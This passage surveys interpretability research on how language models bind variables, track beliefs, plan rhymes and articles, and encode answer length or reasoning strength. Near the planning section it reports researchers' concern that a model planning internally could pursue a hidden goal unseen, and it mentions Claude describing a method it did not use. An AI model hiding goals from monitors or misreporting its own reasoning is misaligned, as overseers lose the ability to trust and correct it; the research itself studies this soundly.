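Even to retrieve a fixed value, a model has to link it to the right name, which researchers call binding. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer model on short programs with 16 assignments. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q among irrelevant ones, and end with a query for z. The trained model answered more than 99.9 per cent of new programs correctly, where the programs had chains of up to four assignments.

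The model learned the task in three stages. At first, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then reached 56 per cent by giving the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. Much later in training, accuracy jumped to 99 per cent as the model learned to follow the chain.

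Wu and colleagues traced the number by changing the 8 to another digit and patching in the resulting hidden states. In layers 6 to 9, the value moves from the "8" to the "b" in q = b, and from there to the "q" in z = q. It reaches the "z" in the question at about layer 10. The same attention head in layer 8 helps with both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests the model has learned a reusable operation.

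This model computes the values of variables before the question specifies which one is needed. The heads in *A Implies B* mostly do not act until the question appears, so this may be another difference between small specialised models and pretrained ones.

The model kept using its shortcut for the first line. If the answer is there, the earliest layers usually copy the number straight to the end of the prompt, and the model uses the slower method only when the shortcut would be wrong. In chains of four assignments, patching could not trace the number past the second one, although the model still answered correctly. The number may travel by several routes at once, so that changing a single position isn't enough to change the answer, but the experiments don't establish this.

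### Looking back in a story

Large pretrained models seem to track which words belong together by numbering them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They then asked the model what one of the characters believes a container holds. If neither character can see the other, Bob should know about the beer but not the coffee.

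The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word "beer", it stores the marks for Bob and the bottle together with the mark for the drink. When Bob and the bottle appear in the question, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt, where attention uses them to find the position with the same marks. This retrieves only the mark "first drink", which the model then uses to fetch the word "beer".

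Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback. The model puts one copy of a mark next to information it may use later and another copy where it will use that information. The first copy serves as an address and the second as a pointer to it. This suits a model that processes a story before it receives the question.

To test the second lookback, they used an original story whose answer was coffee, the second drink. In another story, they reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks, so that the answer was tea, the first drink. They then copied the hidden state at the last position from this story into the original. After layer 56, this changed the answer to tea, as we would expect if the state already contained the word. But between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to beer, the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the copied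 state evidently represented "the first drink", and the model then looked up which drink that was.

If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses another lookback to add what Carla knows to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues changed stories without such a sentence into stories with one. Patching the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question changed it only after layer 31. In the layers between, they had to patch both to change the answer, presumably because a new pointer doesn't match an old address.

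They found similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. However, they analysed only 80 examples per experiment, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. When there were two characters, they also couldn't determine exactly what the model retrieves about the one being observed.

### When the list gets longer

Marks like "first" and "second" become less reliable when there are many items. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of bound words on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that the models combine three ways of looking up a word, which a short example can separate:

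| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the hidden state at the last position from the lower prompt into the upper one, just before the model retrieves the answer. If the state encodes "the second pair" (positional lookup), the model should answer "jam". If the state encodes "whatever goes with Ann" (lexical lookup), the model should answer "ale". If the state points directly to the word "pie" (reflexive lookup), the model should answer "pie".

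The model could also have answered "pie" because the state already contained the answer itself. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source prompt whose answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The earlier state therefore held a pointer to the answer, which didn't work because the original prompt had no "cod" to point to.

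Position almost completely determined the answer at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The models relied more on lexical and reflexive lookup there, depending on where the answer stood in its group. Lexical lookup works well for "What does Ann love?" because the model can store "Ann" at the later word "pie". The model can't store "pie" at the earlier word "Ann", so it uses reflexive lookup to answer "Who loves pie?"

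Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised this in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive methods point to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ depends on the position in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also vary with position.

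On Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that always chose the group at i_P scored only 0.44. The older, purely positional account can do better than that, because a bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the improvement therefore comes from allowing position to be imprecise, and the rest comes from the other two methods.

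These results also limit what we can conclude from the stories about Bob and Carla. A list of two characters has no middle, so positional marks can work well in those stories but still fail in stories with more characters.

Adding unrelated sentences between the groups made Gemma 2 2B rely less on lexical lookup and more on position, although its positional information became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of such text, the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why language models often overlook information in the middle of a long prompt.

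## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

To work out what Bob believes about a bottle, a model only has to find and combine information already in the prompt. A rhyming couplet also constrains a word the model hasn't written yet, because the second line has to make sense and end in a rhyme. If the model doesn't take the rhyme into account until the last word, there may be no rhyming word that fits.

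Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, a token that comes before the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the line freely and picking a rhyme only when it reached the end.

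### Rabbit, habit and green

In the graph, features at the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the "rabbit" features later make "rabbit" more likely at the end of the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".

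The word "like" had also disappeared. In a separate graph for that word, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable. The planned word therefore influences words that come before it.

Lindsey and colleagues then steered the model at one token position at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem. This affected the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could not have done much, but adding "green" elsewhere had no effect either. At later words, the model presumably retrieves the plan by attending to the line break, a kind of step that attribution graphs leave out.

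In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" or "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Both lines make sense, but neither rhymes with "light". The experiment shows that Claude can write a line that ends on a word represented at the line break, but not how often it normally does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked features for the right words, or Claude may have improvised.

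### Forward and backward planning

A model can contain information about a later word without planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore say that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word or concept has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce that word at some point after the next token (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

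If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict its later numbers, but counting in twos takes no planning. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This is forward planning, but it isn't backward planning unless the representation also causes the model to write "is", which it would probably write anyway.

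### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs to represent the noun before it chooses between "a" and "an". All five models chose "a" more than 80 per cent of the time when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" that often when "an" was correct. The two smallest always wrote "a" instead, which is the more common article.

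Smaller models can fail even when they can work out the later word. Another prompt reads "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is" because one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" are active before it writes the article, and they activate features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether these planning features matter by changing their strength. Setting them to zero on prompts that the models had answered correctly made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five on prompts that the models had got wrong made them much better at it. Neither change had much effect when "a" was right, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

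A simple association could produce the same result. Since "an" often comes before "accountant", the features for the noun might directly raise the score of "an". Hanna and Ameisen checked this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and the boost now hurt as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where the models also seem to plan.

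The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also have planning features, and boosting these features helped. When these models wrongly wrote "a", far fewer of the features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". Hanna and Ameisen describe the mechanism in these models as nascent.

### Little preparation for the rhyme

A rhyme can require the model to look a whole line ahead, rather than one word ahead as in the article test. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed correctly about 60 per cent of the time. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

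The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active and make the model attend to the end of the first line. This brings features for the "-ayed" sound into the second line, where they make "laid" more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen next suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from another couplet. The two largest models then used the new rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, which counts as forward planning. The middle of the line changed too, but this might not have made the new rhyme any easier.

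To test whether the new middle words in the steered lines made the new rhyme more likely, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and steered lines. They then had the model finish each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both, so the new middle words had not made it more likely. The experiment may miss some preparation for the rhyme, because the rule for finding rhyme features caught only some of them and the steering often failed.

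In a small minority of couplets, the largest model seemed to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for saying "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen steered with features like this in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding word. They stayed coherent and built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream", in only a few cases, though larger models did this more often.

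They suggest that models learn backward planning late because they have to learn it separately for each kind of context. Preparing for a noun with "an" has little in common with preparing for a rhyme. Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, so poor preparation affects what it can write next.

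### Steering 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method and found signs of planning more widely, in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they calculated a steering vector from 85 first lines for each rhyme.

They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Steering at the last word worked in every model family, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhyme without steering.

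The rest of the line often changed as well. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but with steering it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the new words lead towards the new rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second. This leaves fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". Without the first line, nothing indicates that a rhyme is needed, so if the model still often completes these fragments with the original rhyme, the remaining words must lead towards it. All the models did this more often than chance. Steered lines led towards the new rhyme about as well as normal lines led towards the original one.

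But a model could pass this test without planning from the start of the line. If it ends a line as soon as a rhyming word fits well, that word will be easy to guess from the words before it. Maar and colleagues' closer study of Gemma 2 9B also suggests that the model prepares its rhymes late. Two of its attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually influence the choice of words only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, setting only these two heads' outputs to the values they had under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect.

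Maar and colleagues also steered at the question mark in questions with one-word answers. In all 23 models, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" changed both the answers and the article, from "an" to "a". This result may differ from Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small models always write "a" because Maar and colleagues included a solved example with each article in their prompts and selected questions that small models could answer. Their steering vectors also came from pairs of nouns that take different articles. A vector could therefore promote "a" directly as well as "whale", so the change of article alone doesn't show that the model worked back from the noun.

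### What the line break contains and what the model uses

Steering at the last word of the first line is also a weak test of planning for rhymes. If a model attends back to "wing" only when it produces the rhyme, changing the hidden state over "wing" will still change the rhyme, much as if the researcher had edited the word. The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

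In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters to predict the rhyme each model would write. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than probes at the first words of the second line, although the rhyme was about eight tokens away. In ordinary text, probes for a word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The signal at the line break grew stronger with model size in all three families.

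They then used activation patching to find out whether the models use this information. One pair of first lines ends in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear", so a successful patch from the second into the first makes the model end its line with a word like "appear". The table gives the share of lines that took the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at one position:

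| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching one layer at a time in Gemma 3 27B showed that the information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. In early layers, patching the last word changed the rhyme. At around layer 30 this stopped working and patching the line break began to work, with a peak of 63 per cent at layer 33. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48 to 78 per cent.

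Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying from the last word to the line break. When Ma and Rui sent the other rhyme through these heads alone, 57 per cent of lines used that rhyme, 90 per cent of the peak effect. Random sets of heads had no effect.

In the other models, the information that the probes detected at the line break hardly affects the rhyme. It may be there only because the line break attends to the word before it. Even Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues prevented later words from attending to the line break. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word of the first line.

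It is unclear why this model uses the line break and the others don't. Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. Gemma 3 models give the comma and the line break separate tokens, while the Qwen and Llama models combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models don't use the line break either.

### Planning or looking up the rhyme

A transformer can attend to any earlier word each time it writes a new one, so if one line ends in "fright", the model can wait until the end of the next line to look up the sound it needs to rhyme with. Most of the open models seem to do this. Planning would mean choosing a particular rhyming word first, such as "night", and then choosing the words before it to fit.

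Gemma 3 27B is in between. It copies the rhyme to the line break, but Ma and Rui counted any word with the right sound as a success, so the model may have copied only the sound. Claude's "rabbit" features stand for one particular word, and suppressing them also removed "like" from the line. The Claude result is better evidence of planning, although it comes from a few examples in a model that outsiders can't inspect.

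The smallest models seem to improvise their rhymes. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B the line about the carrot, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word.

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, injected rhyme words into Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at each position of a nearly finished poem. In one Gemma example, injecting the word made it likely only at the last position before the rhyme, where its probability rose from almost zero to 46 per cent. Jacopin first presented such results as a replication of Claude's planning at the line break, but later corrected this, stating that the line break has no causal effect in these models. We would expect an effect just before the rhyme if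 the models were improvising.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) ran a similar test on open models and continued the steering while the model wrote the whole line. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. The steering never redirected the rhyme. The features evidently made the model write the word at once instead of saving it for the end. However, the researchers had looked for features that make a model write a rhyme word, so they could have missed a plan stored in another form.

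### Planning in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in short Python programs. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it removes that token from the program, changes the next token, and changes at least one token between the two. If suppressing the feature has an effect only just before the later token, they call it improvisation.

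Nainani and colleagues applied these criteria to 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solves correctly. They classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation and the other 36 as neither. One of the planned programs sorts a list of pairs by the second item in each. The model has to write a comma after the name of the list and then an instruction containing the number 1, which Python uses to refer to the second item. Features for that "1" are already active when the model chooses the comma. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket and left out the instruction.

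A program can also meet these criteria by accident, since almost any disturbance that changes how the program continues will change the next token and may remove a later one. Nainani and colleagues excluded cases where the output became nonsense or the later token was already in the prompt, but at least one of the remaining cases is doubtful. To compute a tetrahedral number, the model wrote the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6, and they traced its plan for the "2" to a feature on the word "find" in the task description. The model reads "find" before it reads what it has to find, so its hidden state at that word can't contain a plan for this formula.

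The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In the tetrahedral example, it had features for the correct "2" and for an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans it could already form. But there were few problems, and the planned ones may just have been harder.

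### From one word to a longer plan

More recent Claude models also prepare for rhymes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens already showed "fight". When the researchers replaced it with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight".

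The representation of "fight" therefore affects both the rhyme and the word leading up to it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires. But this evidence comes from a single couplet, and the only other word that changed came directly before the rhyme. The researchers also made the replacement at every token position, so the result doesn't show that the model relied on what it had stored at the start of the line.

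These cases show that a model trained to predict the next token can represent a later word and use it to choose earlier ones, but this doesn't mean the same model plans an argument or a long program. A rhyme is unusually easy to plan because the poem's form roughly determines where the word will go and what it should sound like, and only a few words will fit. A longer plan has several parts in a certain order, and a set of active features for single words doesn't specify an order.

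The mechanisms also seem to be specific to each task. The attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen found no single planning circuit in Qwen, and they expect models to learn to plan case by case, starting with those that are common and useful in training. A model may therefore plan its rhymes but not plan in other tasks, or the reverse.

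Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in Qwen 3 14B, but this is equally weak evidence about today's largest models, because planning increased with size in their tests and they had no suitable transcoders for larger open models. They want researchers to keep monitoring planning because a model that plans well internally could pursue a hidden goal without writing anything about it.

Such a goal might never appear as a single word that researchers can trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a direction in the hidden states that stands for a whole action, such as refusing a request, and tracing which features led to it. Researchers could also test for a longer plan by changing one planned step and checking whether the model adjusts the steps before it, as Claude did when it dropped "like" along with "rabbit".

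## What a model encodes about its answer before writing it

Some properties of an answer, such as its length or whether it is right, become visible only as the model writes it. For example, one prompt gives the sentence "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" and asks for one more sentence that introduces an animal. One model described the car cruising down the highway before mentioning a chatty parrot. If a probe can predict the parrot from the hidden states before the model writes the first word of that sentence, those states already contain some information about the parrot, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model had planned to mention it.

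### Probes for six properties

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, ran this test on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on their base versions. They recorded the hidden states at the end of each prompt, let the model answer and labelled the result. For each property, they trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the label from the hidden state:

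| Property | Task for the model | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a general request | – |
| Number of steps | Solve a mathematics problem step by step | – |
| Character | Continue a story with a new animal (one of four) | 25% |
| Final choice | Explain briefly, then choose from A to E | 20% |
| Correctness | Analyse a hard multiple-choice question, then answer | 50% |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then say whether it agrees | 50% |

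The researchers left out stories that named the animal in the first two words and answers that began with the choice, so the probes couldn't succeed just by predicting the next token. The predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. The probes beat chance on the other four properties in both kinds of model. Within a model family, they predicted length and content better in larger models.

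The researchers also added partial answers to their data, including the test data, so some of this accuracy may come from text the model had already written. But for the animal and for correctness, they measured accuracy at successive points in the answer. It was high near the start, fell in the middle and rose towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that models outline the answer, then concentrate on local wording, and finally return to the overall goal. The model may still have access to the information during the dip, because later tokens can attend to the earlier positions that encoded it.

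When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes. This may be partly because the probes had been trained on the lengths of many of the models' answers.

### Prediction without a plan

Anyone would expect "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" to get a longer answer than "What is the capital of France?", without knowing anything about the model. A probe could likewise predict the length of an answer by detecting the question's topic or difficulty. Similar cues could help it predict other features of the answer, since a story about a pond is more likely to include a frog than a parrot, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe that predicts the model's final choice may instead be detecting an answer the model worked out while reading the question, before writing the explanation that leads up to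 it.

Beating chance is therefore too weak a test. A better comparison would be a probe that gets the prompt's text or another model's hidden states, but not the hidden states of the model that writes the answer. Dong and colleagues compared their probes only with chance. Their probes did work on datasets they weren't trained on, though less well, for example when moved from school mathematics to harder problems. This makes quirks of a single dataset an unlikely explanation, but the probes could still be relying on difficulty and topic, which matter in every dataset. All of these results come from decoding, and Dong and colleagues leave open whether the decoded information influences the answer.

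### From the next words to the next paragraph

An earlier study, *Future Lens* (2023), looked only a few tokens ahead. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal, Sun and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last word of such prompts into an unrelated prompt, to see whether the model would still write "York" after "New". When they had optimised the unrelated prompt for this, the token after next matched the original in about 48 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a baseline that predicts each token from the one before it.

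The sample included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy rose with the model's confidence in that token, from 26 per cent where confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent where it was above 90 per cent. Some of this accuracy may therefore come from names and set phrases, where one token largely determines the rest.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover whole paragraphs. They took the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs, inserted them into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model write. In another method, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a text embedding, a vector that a separate decoder turns back into text. They scored the similarity of each result to the real next paragraph:

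| What the text was based on | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Inserted hidden states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Everything before the paragraph | 0.82 |

The linear map produced a related subject 76 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the inserted states. The inserted states recovered moderately specific details more often than the map did, but only in 15 per cent of cases.

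Much of this could reflect the topic of the whole document, which the empty prompt doesn't contain. A test on Gemma 2 9B separates the topic of the next paragraph from that of the current one. The model wrote one paragraph on blockchain and the next on ancient Mayan architecture, and the researchers decoded the hidden states at each token near the break. Before the break, the decoded text had almost nothing to do with architecture. At the break, its similarity to the second paragraph jumped to between 0.50 and 0.60. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.48.

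Gemma therefore seems to retrieve the next topic just before writing about it. It has to choose the first word of the new paragraph at that point anyway, so this is weak evidence of planning ahead. Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the hidden states just after the prompt. The outlines matched the text's subject at least loosely in 61 per cent of cases, but shared even basic details with the text in only 24 per cent. The prompts named the text and its topics, so the subject may have come from them.

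Intervening by moving a hidden state into another prompt shows only that the state contains enough information to produce similar text there. The model may not need that state in the original run, because it can also attend to the prompt and everything it has written. Pochinkov and colleagues say further work should establish how much the signals they found affect what the model writes.

### How long a model will reason

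Reasoning-trained models reason at length before they answer, and they usually write more for harder questions. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the hidden state at the marker that opens the reasoning, before the model has written any of it. On MATH problems, the predicted and actual numbers had a correlation of 0.84 in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The correlation was above 0.8 for models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

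MATH has five levels of difficulty, and Sheng and colleagues don't report how well those levels alone would predict the length of the reasoning. Difficulty is unlikely to fully determine the length, though. According to *DyCon* (2026), QwQ-32B typically reaches the correct answer about a third of the way through its reasoning, so the length also depends on how long the model continues after that.

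To test whether they could control the length, Sheng and colleagues calculated a steering vector for each level from 2 to 5 by contrasting its problems with those on level 1. These four vectors pointed in almost the same direction and were longer for harder levels. The researchers then steered with the average of the four, at a strength λ. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this gave:

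| λ | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 266 | 17% |
| −0.1 | 1,613 | 19% |
| 0 | 5,881 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 6,810 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 7,274 | 54% |

A positive λ makes the end-of-reasoning marker less likely, and a negative λ makes it more likely. On the mathematics benchmarks, steering hardly changed the length of the final answer after that marker. A positive λ doesn't always lengthen the reasoning, since the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned for less time on GPQA at λ = 0.2 than without steering.

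The direction influences length, but it comes from a contrast between hard and easy questions. Steering could raise the model's estimate of a question's difficulty, which would lengthen its reasoning even if it had not planned any particular length. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) instead takes its steering vector from long and short versions of the reasoning for a single example. That vector also lengthened or shortened a distilled model's reasoning on school mathematics problems, so a direction that controls length need not come from differences in difficulty.

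Controlling the length doesn't show that the model set it in advance. Sheng and colleagues added their vector at every layer and every token position, so it also acted while the model was reasoning. To test for planning, researchers could add the vector only at the opening marker and check whether the length still changed.

A model could instead track its progress as it goes. In *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) labelled each token in a reasoning trace with its relative position, so that the 300th of 1,000 tokens gets 0.3. They found a vector θ for which θ·h predicts this number, where h is the token's hidden state at the last layer. The predictions were accurate enough to drive a progress bar, but the text itself also contains clues about position, since "Okay, so I have this problem" tends to come early and "So, the answer should be" late.

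Adding θ to the hidden states shortened the reasoning. On a problem about how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together, the unmodified model repeatedly wrote doubts about its method and had not finished after 2,048 tokens. The steered model reached the correct answer, 720, in 806 tokens. Eisenstadt and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses its estimate of progress. But they added θ after the last attention layer, where it can directly make words that conclude an argument more likely. The intervention shows that θ affects what the model writes, but not that other parts of the model use it to track progress.

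### Computing ahead or reusing what is there

Even when a model encodes information about later text, it may not have computed it for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, though it doesn't help with the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes what it needs for the next token, and the same information is also useful at later positions. For example, a model might represent a question's difficulty because this helps it choose an opening word, and a probe could then use that representation to predict the answer's length.

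They tested this by changing how models train. Let ℓ_j be the prediction error at position j and θ_i the model's weights as used at position i. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using

Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i

The terms with j > i train the computation at position i to reduce errors at later positions. "Myopic" training removes these terms. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but the model gets no training signal to prepare information in them for later use. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must matter.

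The ordinary model did far better than the myopic one on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each position, a small transformer had to output either the current number or the sum of a complicated function applied to each of the previous ten numbers. Calculating the function once at each number is much easier than calculating all ten values when the sum is due. When 30 per cent of positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

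The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that couldn't use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So GPT-2 gets most of the benefit of earlier hidden states without being trained to prepare them for later tokens. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

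This experiment gives stronger evidence than a probe can, because it intervenes on what would cause pre-caching. But it used passages of only 64 tokens, so it could hardly detect preparation for a later paragraph. Small average gains also don't rule out pre-caching in particular cases, such as the rhyme that Claude represents at a line break.

### How far ahead, and along how many paths

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks that need different amounts of foresight. Instead of using probes, they trained a network to compress large sets of hidden states into a small number of codes. If A is the code for the hidden states over the prompt and B the code for the final hidden state at a later token, their mutual information is

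I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. Its absolute value depends on the compression, so the researchers compared values only within each experiment.

They trained small models from scratch for each task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can follow, the information about later hidden states fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the other task, the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path from a start node to a goal. Here the information didn't fall steadily. For paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second node than the first. This would make sense if the model works backwards from the goal, as Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model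 does.

Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy path that shared no nodes with them. When the model had written one correct path, the researchers measured how much information its hidden states for the prompt contained about the other correct path and about the decoy. The hidden states contained 7.6 times as much about the correct path when the paths were short. The ratio was 1.45 for longer paths, where the model found a correct path only 60 per cent of the time. Copying the prompt wouldn't explain the difference, because the prompt lists the connections of all three paths.

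Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness. However, the model may not be comparing the two paths, because a search backwards from the goal could reach both before settling on one. Mutual information also can't show causation. The prompt's hidden states and those at a later token depend on the same graph, so they would share information even if the model worked out each node only when it had to write it. The researchers did not alter any hidden states, for instance to remove the unused path and see whether the model still found the one it wrote.

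## What written reasoning contributes to the answer

If a probe can predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, that reasoning may contribute nothing to the answer. But some problems take too many steps for one forward pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results. To find 8493 × 7, for example, it might write:

3 × 7 = 21, digit 1, carry 2

9 × 7 + 2 = 65, digit 5, carry 6

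4 × 7 + 6 = 34, digit 4, carry 3

8 × 7 + 3 = 59

The product is 59451. Three questions about such text are easy to confuse. Does the text cause the answer, so that a different carry would lead to a different product? Does it describe how the model computed the answer? Did the model need it, or could the model have answered correctly without it? A "yes" to one question doesn't imply a "yes" to the others. For example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 described a valid method, but not the one it had used.

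### How a model reads its own steps

Each line of the multiplication combines the last carry with the next digit of 8493. Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, studied how a transformer brings two such pieces together in a simpler task. The prompt is a list of zeros and ones, and the model has to say whether the number of ones is odd (1) or even (0). It writes a running result for each item, so for 1, 0, 1, 1 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1. If x_t is item number t and s_t the result after it, each step computes

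s_t = F(s_{t−1}, x_t)
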